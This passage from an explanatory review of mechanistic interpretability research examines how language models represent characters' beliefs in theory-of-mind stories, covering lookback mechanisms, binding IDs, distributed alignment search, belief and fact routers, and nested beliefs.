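| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Each drink in the story | The ordering IDs of its character and container, and its own |
| By 34 | Last token | The ordering IDs of the character and container in the question |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ordering ID of the right drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The drink itself |

The answer lookback takes place between layers 52 and 56.

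### An answer that neither story gives

The answer lookback experiment is the most convincing. In the original story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. The counterfactual story puts Carla and her cup first and uses two new drinks, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the counterfactual into the run on the original.

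| If the transplanted vector carries | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| A reference to Carla and her cup | Coffee |
| The word "tea" | Tea |
| A pointer to the first drink | Beer |

Making the swap at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently caused the model to output "beer", which neither run produces on its own. The counterfactual story doesn't mention beer, so the transplanted vector can't have supplied the word. It must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then used to retrieve "beer" from the original story. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model had already retrieved the word by then.

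But the story has only two drinks, so "beer" would also be the most likely answer if the swap just stopped the model from answering "coffee". A story with three drinks is a better test, because only one of the two wrong drinks matches the algorithm's prediction. The researchers ran this version on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and report that the model uses the same two lookbacks.

The test of the binding lookback uses a counterfactual that tells the same story with its two sentences in the opposite order, so the right answer to the question about Carla's cup is "coffee" in both versions. The researchers replaced the activations at each drink in the original with those at the same word in the counterfactual. This leaves the word "beer" unchanged but gives it the labels of the second character, container and drink. If the algorithm is right, the model should now answer the question about Carla with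 "beer" instead of "coffee". It did, most reliably when the activations were replaced in layers 33 to 38.

In a third experiment, the researchers swapped the labels at the characters and containers. This changed the answer in layers 20 to 34, but only when they held the activations at the drinks fixed. The algorithm also predicts that the answer stays the same when those activations aren't fixed, because the pointer and the address then both come from the swapped labels and still match.

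The evidence about attention is less direct, because these experiments swap residual stream vectors and do not intervene on the attention between a pointer and its address. However, the researchers compared the attention heads' weights with the directions that hold the answer pointer. The heads that read most strongly from those directions were in the later layers, where the algorithm requires them.

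### How the model uses what Bob can see

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should believe that the cup contains coffee. The researchers propose a third operation, the *visibility lookback*, to explain how the model takes this into account. At the visibility sentence, the model forms a visibility ID, a label for the relation between the two characters. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, the later tokens receive information about the character being observed.

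To test this, the researchers used stories where one character can't see the other's actions and the right answer is "unknown". They transplanted activations into the model's run on these stories from stories where the character can see those actions, and checked whether the model then named the right drink instead of answering "unknown".

| Tokens swapped | Layers where the answer changes |
|---|---|
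| The visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the swap works only if it includes both sets of tokens. Prakash and colleagues infer that the lookback happens in these layers. The visibility sentence carries the address and the later tokens carry the pointer, so swapping only one of them leaves an address and pointer that don't match.

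A gap like this could also appear without a pointer. If the model copied the visibility information directly to the question over several layers, a swap partway through would replace only some of it at either set of tokens. The evidence for this lookback is therefore weaker than the evidence for the answer lookback, where the swap produced an answer that copying could not explain.

The researchers are also unsure what the payload is. They blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to the sentences before it, then restored it one layer at a time. Blocking reduced the success of the intervention, and accuracy stayed low past layer 15, by which point they think the characters' ordering IDs have formed. They conclude that the visibility sentence collects something else from the earlier text and speculate that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID.

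As the researchers acknowledge, a story with two characters can't show which of two things the model does when Bob can see Carla. It could add her ordering ID to the search and find the drink bound to "second character, second container", or it could stop requiring the character to match, since the cup alone leads to the coffee. A third character whom Bob cannot see would help distinguish these possibilities. They did write stories with three characters, but none of the three models consistently answered the versions with visibility sentences.

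### Other stories and other models

Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one, the original prompt is the version of Noor's story in which the right answer is "almond milk", the second state of the pitcher. The counterfactual prompt is an unrelated story in which the right answer is "thrilling plot", the first state in that story. When they replaced the last token's activations in the original with those from the counterfactual in layers 33 to 51, the model answered "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. When they did this after layer 59, it answered "thrilling plot".

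The layers are close to those in CausalToM, and the words "oat milk" can't have come from a story about a plot. But in BigToM, the first state is usually the right answer when the character has missed the change. The transplanted vector may therefore have carried either "first state" or "this character missed the change". Either would lead to oat milk. CausalToM doesn't have this problem, because the order of the drinks there is unrelated to what anyone missed.

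Another BigToM experiment swapped activations between true-belief and false-belief stories. Swapping the activations for the sentence about what the character perceived switched the model's answer when done at layers up to 17. Swapping only the question's activations worked after layer 26, and swapping both worked at every layer. The visibility lookback in CausalToM shows a similar pattern.

The directions differed significantly between the two datasets, even when they seemed to carry the same information, such as the pointer to the right answer. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that probe directions for BigToM and ToMi were only moderately similar. The model may therefore go through the same steps on different kinds of story but use different activations for them. The researchers who ran the CausalToM experiments call their BigToM results preliminary because they could not repeat all of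 those experiments on BigToM.

They repeated the main CausalToM experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and report that both models use the same mechanism. Because they lacked the computing power to search for the smaller sets of directions in these models, they swapped only whole residual stream vectors.

### Ignorance is not false belief

No character in CausalToM holds a false belief. Nobody refills or empties a container, so each character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. Every answer in the table of questions above is therefore either true or "unknown".

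This limits what the binding and answer lookbacks can show about belief. A model that answers "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" with "coffee" could give the same answer to "What does the cup contain?" The binding lookback does use the character, since the answer to some questions changed from "unknown" to a drink when the researchers swapped only the character labels. But the model could do this with only a record of who filled which container and the prompt's rule that a character knows nothing else.

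Prakash and colleagues conclude that they have mapped how the model processes "partial knowledge and false beliefs". The CausalToM experiments support the claim about partial knowledge. The evidence on false beliefs comes from BigToM, where the shortcut based on "does not see" and the order of mention also gives the right answers. A model could carry out this shortcut with the same parts as the proposed algorithm, namely a signal from the perception sentence and a pointer to the first or second state. The BigToM experiments therefore can't show whether the model infers what Noor believes.

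A small change to CausalToM would test false belief directly. Carla could secretly replace the beer in Bob's bottle with wine, which would bind two drinks to the same bottle. The model would have to retrieve "beer" when asked about Bob's belief and "wine" when asked about Carla's. Varying which drink the story mentions first would prevent the model from relying on order alone.

The lookbacks may also be only one way the model gets to an answer. Steele and colleagues, who build on this work, found that when a text states a belief outright, the model moves that information into the activations that hold the answer without using a lookback.

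### Binding in texts without beliefs

Most of the algorithm comes from research on entity binding, the more general problem of how a model keeps track of which things in a text belong together. A model reading about a green square and a blue circle, for example, must not mix up the colours. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that models attach matching vectors, called binding IDs, to an entity and its attribute. They observed this in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) then identified a small set of directions that encode order of mention, and showed that intervening on them affects which attribute a model retrieves. Prakash and colleagues take the term "ordering ID" from that paper.

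The attention heads that track boxes in LLaMA-7B have similarly separate roles. The binding and answer lookbacks appear to apply this general mechanism to sentences about what people did. The visibility lookback is the most specific to belief and has the weakest evidence. Whether binding of this kind counts as tracking a mental state is a separate question.

### When the list gets longer

Labels such as "first" and "second" work less well in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested how models retrieve bound entities from lists of up to 20 groups, and noted that the lookback paper had looked at only two or three.

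One of their examples begins with Ann loving ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the counterfactual, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers transplant the last token's activations from the counterfactual just before the model fetches its answer. The result depends on what those activations refer to:

| Mechanism | What the activations refer to | Answer after the swap |
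|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pie, by a direct pointer to the answer | Pie |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Its signal there was spread over neighbouring groups, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms helped to pick the right one. The pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

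Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the mixture with a formula that gives each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref · 1[i = i_R]

The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, the group the positional mechanism points to. Its width σ depends on that group's place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of one group, i_L for the lexical mechanism and i_R for the reflexive one, with a weight that also depends on the group's place in the list. On one task with Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 would be a perfect match. A positional mechanism that always picks exactly one group scored 0.44, worse than assigning every group the same probability.

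In a CausalToM story, each character comes either first or last, where order of mention works best, and even the three-character version has only one character in the middle. The results of Prakash and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, but a poor guide to how a model would handle a novel or a long meeting transcript. A model could still use lookbacks there, with pointers that refer to a name or an answer as well as a position. This possibility is untested, since none of the ten tasks that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied involves beliefs.

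### When things change

False-belief stories also require a change to an earlier state, which CausalToM leaves out. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. Each text in their study lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a question about what is in one of the boxes.

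The models don't seem to update a record of the boxes as they read. In CodeLlama-13B (2023), linear probes on the last token predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with almost 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). The model apparently retrieves the relevant information once it reaches the question, which fits the idea of lookbacks. It also handles an added object much like one in the original list, using the same directions to pass on information about the object's position.

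When an object is removed, the model instead marks it with a tag that makes it a less likely answer. The tag that affects the answer isn't tied to a particular box. When a text describes removing a hat from Box 0 but the only hat is in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly treats the hat in Box 3 as gone in 84% of cases, and the newer Llama-3.1-70B does so in 49%. Erasing the tag made the model treat the hat as present again in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 59% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

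A similar tag could lead to wrong answers in a false-belief story. After Anne moves Sally's marble out of the basket, the model must treat the marble as gone when asked where it is, but as still in the basket when asked where Sally thinks it is. A tag that applies to the marble throughout the story can't make that distinction. Tang and colleagues did not test beliefs, though, so models may handle such stories in another way.

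### Newer models and richer stories

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. The stories include deception, misperception and news that arrives late, and many of the questions ask what one character thinks another believes. Gemma answered only 33% of all questions correctly, and Qwen only 25%.

For the correct answers, the researchers blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the story at a time. Hiding the paragraph that settles the answer lowered the answer's log-probability by 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen3. Even the smaller drop made the answer more than 150,000 times less likely. Hiding random paragraphs had almost no effect.

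In a separate experiment on questions about three characters, You and colleagues swapped activations between questions that differed in one name. Information about the changed character moved directly from that name to the last token, with little sign of passing through the other characters' names.

Both results are consistent with the lookback account's prediction that the model retrieves the answer from one place in the story when it reaches the question. They don't show how the model finds that place. In these longer stories, it could use order of mention, the characters' names or both.

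## Where a character's belief is kept apart from the facts

None of the characters in CausalToM is ever mistaken, so those stories can't show how a model keeps a false belief apart from the truth. In a preprint from July 2026, Steele and colleagues studied this with texts that state both, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue", but answers "red" when asked about the cup itself. The activations at the word "blue" might combine the colour with the fact that Anna believes it. Or the model might store both colours in a neutral form and select the relevant one in a separate step. The experiments favour the second explanation.

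### Two colours in either order

Each text gives the object two colours, and the researchers randomised the order of the two sentences. A model that always repeats the first colour, or always the last, is right only half the time. A model that always outputs the object's actual colour gets every question about Anna wrong.

Anna's belief about the cup is an *asserted* belief, because the text states it. *Derived* beliefs are ones the reader must infer from what someone could perceive. For these, the researchers used the painting stories from their comparison of model sizes, in which Carol sees one painter at work but not the other. The shortcut that works on BigToM fails on these stories. Carol's belief matches the earlier colour in some stories and the later colour in others, but she misses something in all of them, so a "not" doesn't indicate which colour her belief matches.

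Because the texts state Anna's belief outright, a model can find the answer by matching words. The question names Anna and the cup, and only one sentence in the text mentions both. The texts still test whether a model can keep two conflicting colours apart, but not whether it understands what believing is.

The main experiments used the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, all released in 2023 or 2024. The researchers counted a model's results only if it answered both kinds of question accurately. Qwen2.5-14B met this standard on all five samples of texts, but the 7B version met it on only one, so the 14B results are more reliable.

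### Learning which directions to swap

The researchers located the colours with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It is an interchange intervention in which a search decides what to swap. The search looks for a subspace, meaning a few directions in the activations together with all their combinations:

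1. Choose a layer, a token and a number of directions. Start with random directions at right angles to each other, and make them the columns of a matrix P.
2. Take two texts, such as the original and a source text in which Anna believes the cup is green.
3. Replace the part of the original activations that lies along those directions with the matching part from the source. This is the swap from the CausalToM experiments, with W = P Pᵀ.
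4. Adjust P by gradient descent to make the intended answer, here "green", more likely. The loss is the average of −log p(intended answer) over the training pairs. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
5. Test the finished subspace on new texts.

Simpler ways of choosing a direction can fail. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), compares several on Qwen2.5-3B, using texts in which a cup has one colour in reality and another in a painting. Swapping along the average difference between the two kinds of text changed 58% of answers to the painting's colour, the same as swapping along a random direction. A single learned direction changed 88%, two changed 97%, and four changed all of them. The random result is high because swapping along almost any direction transfers some information about the source text's colour, so a DAS score means little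 unless it is compared with the score for a random subspace of the same size.

A successful swap also doesn't show what a subspace represents. In one of the first DAS experiments, a subspace appeared to encode whether one word's meaning entails another's, but it turned out to consist of smaller parts that encoded the words' identities.

### Asserted and derived beliefs

If the model stores asserted and derived beliefs in the same form, a subspace trained to change one kind of answer should also change the other. Steele and colleagues measure this transfer as a share of the subspace's effect on the questions it was trained for. A score of 1 means the subspace works equally well on both sets of questions, and 0 means it does no better on the new questions than a random subspace.

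In base models, transfer was between 0.74 and 0.97, and the two subspaces shared about three directions, which the researchers call a *value slot*.

Derived and asserted beliefs still depend on different parts of the text. Changing which painter Carol saw altered Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her derived belief in 99% of cases, and the figures for Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B were almost the same. When the text asserted a belief, adding a sentence about what someone saw changed none of the Qwen models' answers and 5% of Mistral's.

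One test used 80 texts to check whether GPT-4o-mini updates a character's stated belief about an object's colour after the object is repainted. When the character saw the repainting, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. When the character didn't see it, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time. When the text restated the original belief after a repainting that the character had seen, the model always went back to the stated colour. A rule based only on the last colour mentioned would not produce this pattern, but the test measured only the model's answers, not how it reached them.

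The researchers conclude that an asserted belief goes straight into the value slot, while a derived one gets there through a lookback of the kind Prakash and colleagues described. The evidence for that lookback is indirect, because changing the text shows that the answer depends on what Carol saw, but not where in the model that information takes effect. Timing is also a problem if a story describes the painting before it mentions what Carol saw, because the activations at the painted colour can't yet depend on her belief. A slot at that word can hold the colour, but the step that makes it Carol's belief has to come later.

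Instruction tuning seems to make the transfer lopsided in Qwen:

| Model | Asserted subspace on derived beliefs | Derived subspace on asserted beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The researchers suggest that tuning enlarges the step that derives a belief, so a subspace trained on asserted beliefs misses part of what is needed for derived beliefs. But transfer in the tuned OLMo-2-7B was nearly equal in both directions. Lopsided transfer can also appear without tuning. The companion paper reports an even more lopsided pair, 0.33 and 0.86, in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, for colours that depend on a hypothetical condition.

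### The slot holds facts as well

A subspace trained to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about the real cup, almost as well as it did on the original questions. This should have failed if the slot marked a colour as somebody's belief. In the table, 1 again means full transfer, and a random subspace scored 0.03.

| Base model | Belief questions right | Fact questions right | Transfer between belief and fact |
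|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the result held at five layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network. In Qwen2.5-14B, transfer was 0.94 when the texts were about materials instead of colours.

The model represents the colour Anna believes the cup to be (blue) and its actual colour (red) at different tokens, but the same few directions encode the colour at both. The term "shared slot" can therefore be misleading, since the two colours share a format rather than a location. The shared format is not very surprising, because it would be wasteful for a model to encode "blue" one way after "believes" and another way after "in reality". But it is evidence against the idea that the model answers from a single representation that fuses "blue" with "according to Anna".

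### Two routers at the question

The slot doesn't distinguish belief from fact, but the researchers found that distinction at the last token of the question, just before the model answers.

The researchers began with a question that didn't specify whose view to give, and the models usually answered with the fact, "red". They then ran the model on a separate text stating a belief about a different object in a different colour, such as a green door. They used DAS to find a subspace at the last token where swapping in activations from this text would change the original answer to Anna's belief, "blue". If the swapped activations carried a colour, the model should answer "green", but if they carried something like "give the belief", it should answer "blue", which appears only in the original text.

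The model answered "blue" in 100% of cases, and never "green". The reverse swap worked equally well, turning answers about the belief into answers about the fact. Steele and colleagues call these subspaces *routers*. As in the experiment where Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered "beer" after a swap from a story without beer, the transplanted activations determined which item the model retrieved from the original text, but did not supply the item itself.

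The two routers are largely separate. Using one in place of the other produced at most 0.28 of the full effect in any model, and close to zero in Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The researchers counted the routers as separate if this score was below 0.30, a threshold they set before running the experiment on Mistral and OLMo. The Qwen scores are closest to the threshold, so they are weaker evidence of separation than the Mistral and OLMo scores.

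In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a belief router trained on questions with "believes" also worked on questions with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't just detecting the word "believes". However, all of these questions come from short, similar texts.

### What a perfect probe missed

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace that controls the colour of the answer does not distinguish Anna's belief from the fact. A probe at the colour words distinguished them perfectly, which on its own would suggest that the model separates the two there.

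Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, found a similar gap in a task with no characters. They asked language models how much time separates calendar dates. A probe could recover the day of the year from a layer's activations, but removing the probe's direction had no effect on the answers. Removing a four-dimensional subspace that DAS had found in the same layer made performance collapse.

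In the belief experiment, Steele and colleagues trained their subspace to change the colour, which didn't require it to include information about whose colour it was. The model may still use that information. To answer "blue", it has to find the right colour word, and the difference that the probe reads could be part of the address that a lookback uses to find it. Researchers could test this by swapping only the values along the probe's direction between the two colour words and leaving the slots unchanged. If Anna's answer then became "red" and the factual answer became "blue", that would show that the model uses the difference the probe reads.

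### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

A text can give an object a second colour in ways other than describing a character's belief. A red cup may look green in a painting, may have been blue yesterday, or might be white if things were different. Formal semantics, which describes meaning using logic, treats these as different kinds of context. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that they all involve the same operation, which opens a "mental space" where the object can have different properties.

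*One mechanism for many mental spaces* tests which view better describes language models. It covers nine kinds of context: paintings, beliefs, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals, possibilities and reported speech. For five kinds, the researchers trained a subspace at the question to switch the answer from the real colour to the alternative one, then applied it unchanged to the other kinds. They scored the result as

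transfer index = (effect on other contexts − random effect) / (effect on the same context − random effect)

| Model | Answers switched in other contexts | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

A random subspace of the same size switched only 28–38% of answers. The researchers had decided in advance to count an index of at least 0.7 as evidence of one shared mechanism. All three averages meet that threshold, although some individual runs of Qwen and Falcon3 are below it. A subspace trained on the past also worked on the future, a context not used in training.

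The painting's subspace transferred less well than the rest, while belief did not stand out. Subspaces transferred slightly better between beliefs and hypotheticals than between other pairs of different kinds.

The mechanism that separates Anna's belief from the facts does not seem to be specific to belief. The clearest evidence is from Pythia-2.8b, which has the highest transfer index of the three models but followed the last colour on the painting stories. A model can evidently have a general mechanism for switching to an alternative colour without being able to infer what someone believes from what they saw.

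The high transfer could also arise because each text offers only two colours, the real one and one alternative. A subspace that meant only "not the real one" would work equally well for beliefs, paintings and memories. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether two non-factual contexts have separate routers. It would help to test a text in which the cup is really red, Anna believes it is blue and a painting shows it as green. A router for beliefs should give "blue", while one that only excludes the real colour could give either "blue" or "green".

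Some routers seem to be more specific. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the router for what Alice "used to believe" had no effect on questions about what she believes now, and the reverse was also true. The two beliefs largely shared a value slot in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where this was measured. Similarly, a painting inside a belief had a new router but a shared slot. The models handled "might believe" much less well. When a text said that someone might believe the cup was blue but in fact believed it was red, they often answered "red" to both questions.

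Even the route by which a model derives a belief is partly shared with other contexts. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on derived beliefs gave almost complete control (0.996) over colours the model had to infer for a painting. The earlier step of working out what someone knows from what they saw may be specific to belief, but neither paper locates it inside a model.

The companion paper also found that changing the colour a model reports does not always change the colour it reasons with. It gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. Intervening on one learned subspace changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the object. Intervening on another always changed who received it, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The two were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where intervening on the subspace for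 the reported colour also changed the recipient in about half the cases. If beliefs work the same way, the subspace that controls what a model says Anna believes may not be the one that controls where it expects her to look, and a study using only belief questions could not detect this.

### Could the search find something the model doesn't use?

DAS searches for directions that produce a particular answer, and a powerful enough search might find them even if the model never uses them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly mild assumptions, a search that can transform the activations in any reversible way can match any neural network to any algorithm.

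They also showed that this happens in practice, using a task where the model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With complex, non-linear transformations, the search reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models whose parameters were still random. Those models had learned nothing, so the solution must have come from the search. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences.

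Steele and colleagues allow only linear subspaces, so the proof doesn't apply directly to their work. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this restriction. It reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues found that the results of linear searches matched the models' real abilities more closely. But these searches sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the solution.

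Linear searches can also mistakenly connect information that the model doesn't use to a pathway that the text never activates. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example with two numbers. Changing the text raises only the first number, by 1, while the answer depends only on the second. Copying both numbers from one run to another has no effect on the answer, because the second number is the same in both runs. But swapping only the part that lies along the diagonal adds ½ to each number, which changes the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) described this illusion, though another group disputed the paper's interpretation.

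Steele and colleagues reply with an ablation. They ran the models on ordinary questions, swapped nothing in, and removed the part of the activations that lay along a router:

h_new = (I − P Pᵀ) h

| Model and question | Correct before | Correct without the router |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, belief | 96% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B, fact | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fact | 77% | 2% |

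Removing a random subspace of the same size, or a router trained for a different position, had little effect. The wrong answers also tended to be the competing colour, as expected if the models need the routers to choose between the two colours.

This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out the illusion. In the two-number example, removing the diagonal part also changes the second number unless the two numbers add up to zero. An ablation can therefore change the answer even when the text never affects it through that pathway.

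Another control failed. Swapping in the belief router should make no difference when the model already answers a question with the belief, but in Qwen it sometimes disrupted the answer. In Mistral, swapping in the router preserved 67% of answers and swapping in a random subspace preserved 63%, a difference too small to be informative. Steele and colleagues traced the Qwen problem to source texts that produce slightly unusual activations. If so, the swap does more than change whether the model answers with the belief or the fact.

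Two other checks test for the illusion more directly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends removing the part of a direction that has no effect on later computation, then repeating the swap with what remains. In the two-number example, the effect disappears, whereas a direction that the model uses should keep most of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned swap with copying the whole activation vector at the same place. They found that DAS often changes the output more than the full copy does, and that most of the excess comes from training the search to make its target answer as likely as possible. For the routers, the full copy would also bring in the colour from the source text, so the comparison would need source texts whose colours match the original's.

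## Beliefs about beliefs

"Ben thinks the cup is blue" describes a first-order belief, and "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue" describes a second-order one. Each extra "thinks" raises the order by one. The sentence about Anna can be true whatever colour the cup is and whatever Ben thinks, because it only describes Anna's view of Ben.

Suppose Anna and Ben look at a blue cup together and then leave. Ben comes back without Anna knowing and finds that the cup is green. Later Anna comes back alone and finds it yellow. After she leaves, somebody paints it red. What colour does Anna think Ben thinks the cup is? The right answer is blue, the last colour she knows he saw. Someone who answers green has mistakenly given Ben's actual belief, while yellow is Anna's own belief and red is the cup's actual colour.

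| Answer | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| Blue | What Anna thinks Ben thinks |
| Green | Ben's own belief |
| Yellow | Anna's own belief |
| Red | The facts |

If a story uses fewer colours, two of these rows must have the same answer, so a model can answer correctly without representing one agent's belief about another's belief.

### Two framings and a boundary near 8B

In an appendix that they describe as preliminary, Steele and colleagues tested second-order belief with two colours. Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows it is really red, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The right answer is "blue", and guessing between the two colours gives 50% accuracy. They used 200 texts for each open model and 60 for each model accessed through a company's API.

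Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B was right only 9% of the time, so it nearly always said "red", while its instruction-tuned version was right 94% of the time. Tuned models below about 7 billion parameters also failed. Steele and colleagues report that the 3B model was right 36% of the time.

The researchers then tried a second framing, in which one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another moves it. The model is asked where the second character thinks the first believes the object is. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97%, and GPT-4o and two tuned models with 70 and 72 billion parameters made no mistakes. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had scored 88% on the first framing, fell to between 57% and 65%. Its accuracy differed by 60 to 70 points depending on which location the text mentioned first, so it was mostly answering by position. At around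 8 billion parameters, passing one version of the test doesn't mean that a model will pass the other.

Neither framing requires a model to represent nested beliefs, though. In the first, "blue" is also Ben's own belief, and in the second, the old location is also where the first character thinks the object is. A model that ignores "Anna thinks" gets every answer right by treating the question as a first-order one about Ben. The base models' usual error is also ambiguous, because red is both the real colour and Anna's own belief.

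The same problem affects an experiment on prompting. Worked examples barely helped the base models, which scored 11% at 7B and 37% at 14B. When prompted to write down Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of it, they scored 99% and 100%. Steele and colleagues conclude that base models can compose the two steps when prompted to, but the second step only has to repeat the word "blue" from the first.

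### Recursion or one level used again

Two hypotheses could explain how a model answers such questions when it does get them right.

The first is that it has a recursive structure, in which one person's view can contain another's. Let w be the real situation, and let A(w) be the situation as Anna takes it to be, including what she thinks other people have seen. Ben's own view is B(w). To find what Anna thinks Ben thinks, the model starts from her version of events and works out Ben's view within it:

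B(A(w))

A third-order belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks, is C(B(A(w))). The same operations work at any depth. Their order matters, because A(B(w)) is what Ben thinks Anna thinks, not what Anna thinks Ben thinks.

The second hypothesis is that the model has machinery for only one level of belief and reuses it. It would treat "what Anna thinks Ben thinks" as one more context, like a painting or a memory, with its own router and the usual value slot for the colour. Steele and colleagues favour this view and call nested belief "a flat re-application of one-level machinery". Such a model would have to distinguish more contexts at each level of nesting. With four characters, there are 4 possible first-order beliefs about the cup, 12 second-order, 36 third-order and 108 fourth-order, excluding chains like "Anna thinks Anna thinks".

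The hypotheses make different predictions about what researchers should find inside a model at third and fourth order:

| What to examine | If the structure is recursive | If one level is used again |
|---|---|---|
| The router for a third- or fourth-order belief | Contains parts that also work in second-order questions | Is new at each depth, with no reusable parts |
| Anna's picture of Ben's view, in a question about what she thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | Disturbing it changes the answer | Disturbing it has little effect |
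| A fourth-order question with an unfamiliar combination of names | The model can build the answer from steps it already performs | The model needs a way to find that particular belief in the text |

A model could fail at high orders of belief whether or not it uses a recursive procedure. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so even a recursive procedure would run out of layers at some depth, unless the model wrote out its intermediate steps. In tests by You and colleagues, the average accuracy of four frontier models, answering directly, fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth order, but this drop is weak evidence about whether the models use recursion.

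In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained small transformers only on first-order questions about stories in which people leave a room one by one. The models then scored well above chance on second- and third-order questions, which might seem to be evidence of recursion. In the simplest stories, with four characters and three containers, second-order accuracy was 78.7%, against 33.3% for guessing.

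But guessing among the containers is too easy a baseline, because every correct nested answer in this dataset is the own belief of somebody named in the question. At second order it is the second person's belief if the first person saw them leave, and otherwise the first person's. In the simplest stories, this "saw them leave" relation holds for 4 of the 12 ordered pairs of characters. If the questions draw pairs at random, a network that ignores the second name and always gives the first person's belief will be right in two thirds of cases, plus a third of the rest by coincidence:

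2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 78%

The networks scored almost exactly this. With six characters and seven such links, the same rule would give about 84%, but the networks scored 65.9%. Wang and Wang did not examine the networks' activations, and the networks' scores are not evidence of nesting.

### The same slot and a different router

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of two models they studied, Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to control answers about first-order beliefs and another to control answers about second-order beliefs, then tested each on the other kind of question. The first-order subspace had 90% of its usual effect on second-order answers, and the second-order subspace had its full effect on first-order answers. The two subspaces shared about three directions. They conclude that the model reuses the first-order value slot for nested beliefs.

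This result comes from one model, and the appendix doesn't give the number of texts. Either hypothesis would also predict it. The slot holds colours in a format that the model also uses for facts, so it would be surprising if a nested belief needed a different format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct couldn't handle three-colour texts, so the test presumably used two colours. If so, the supposedly second-order subspace may have come from a model that was just answering about Ben.

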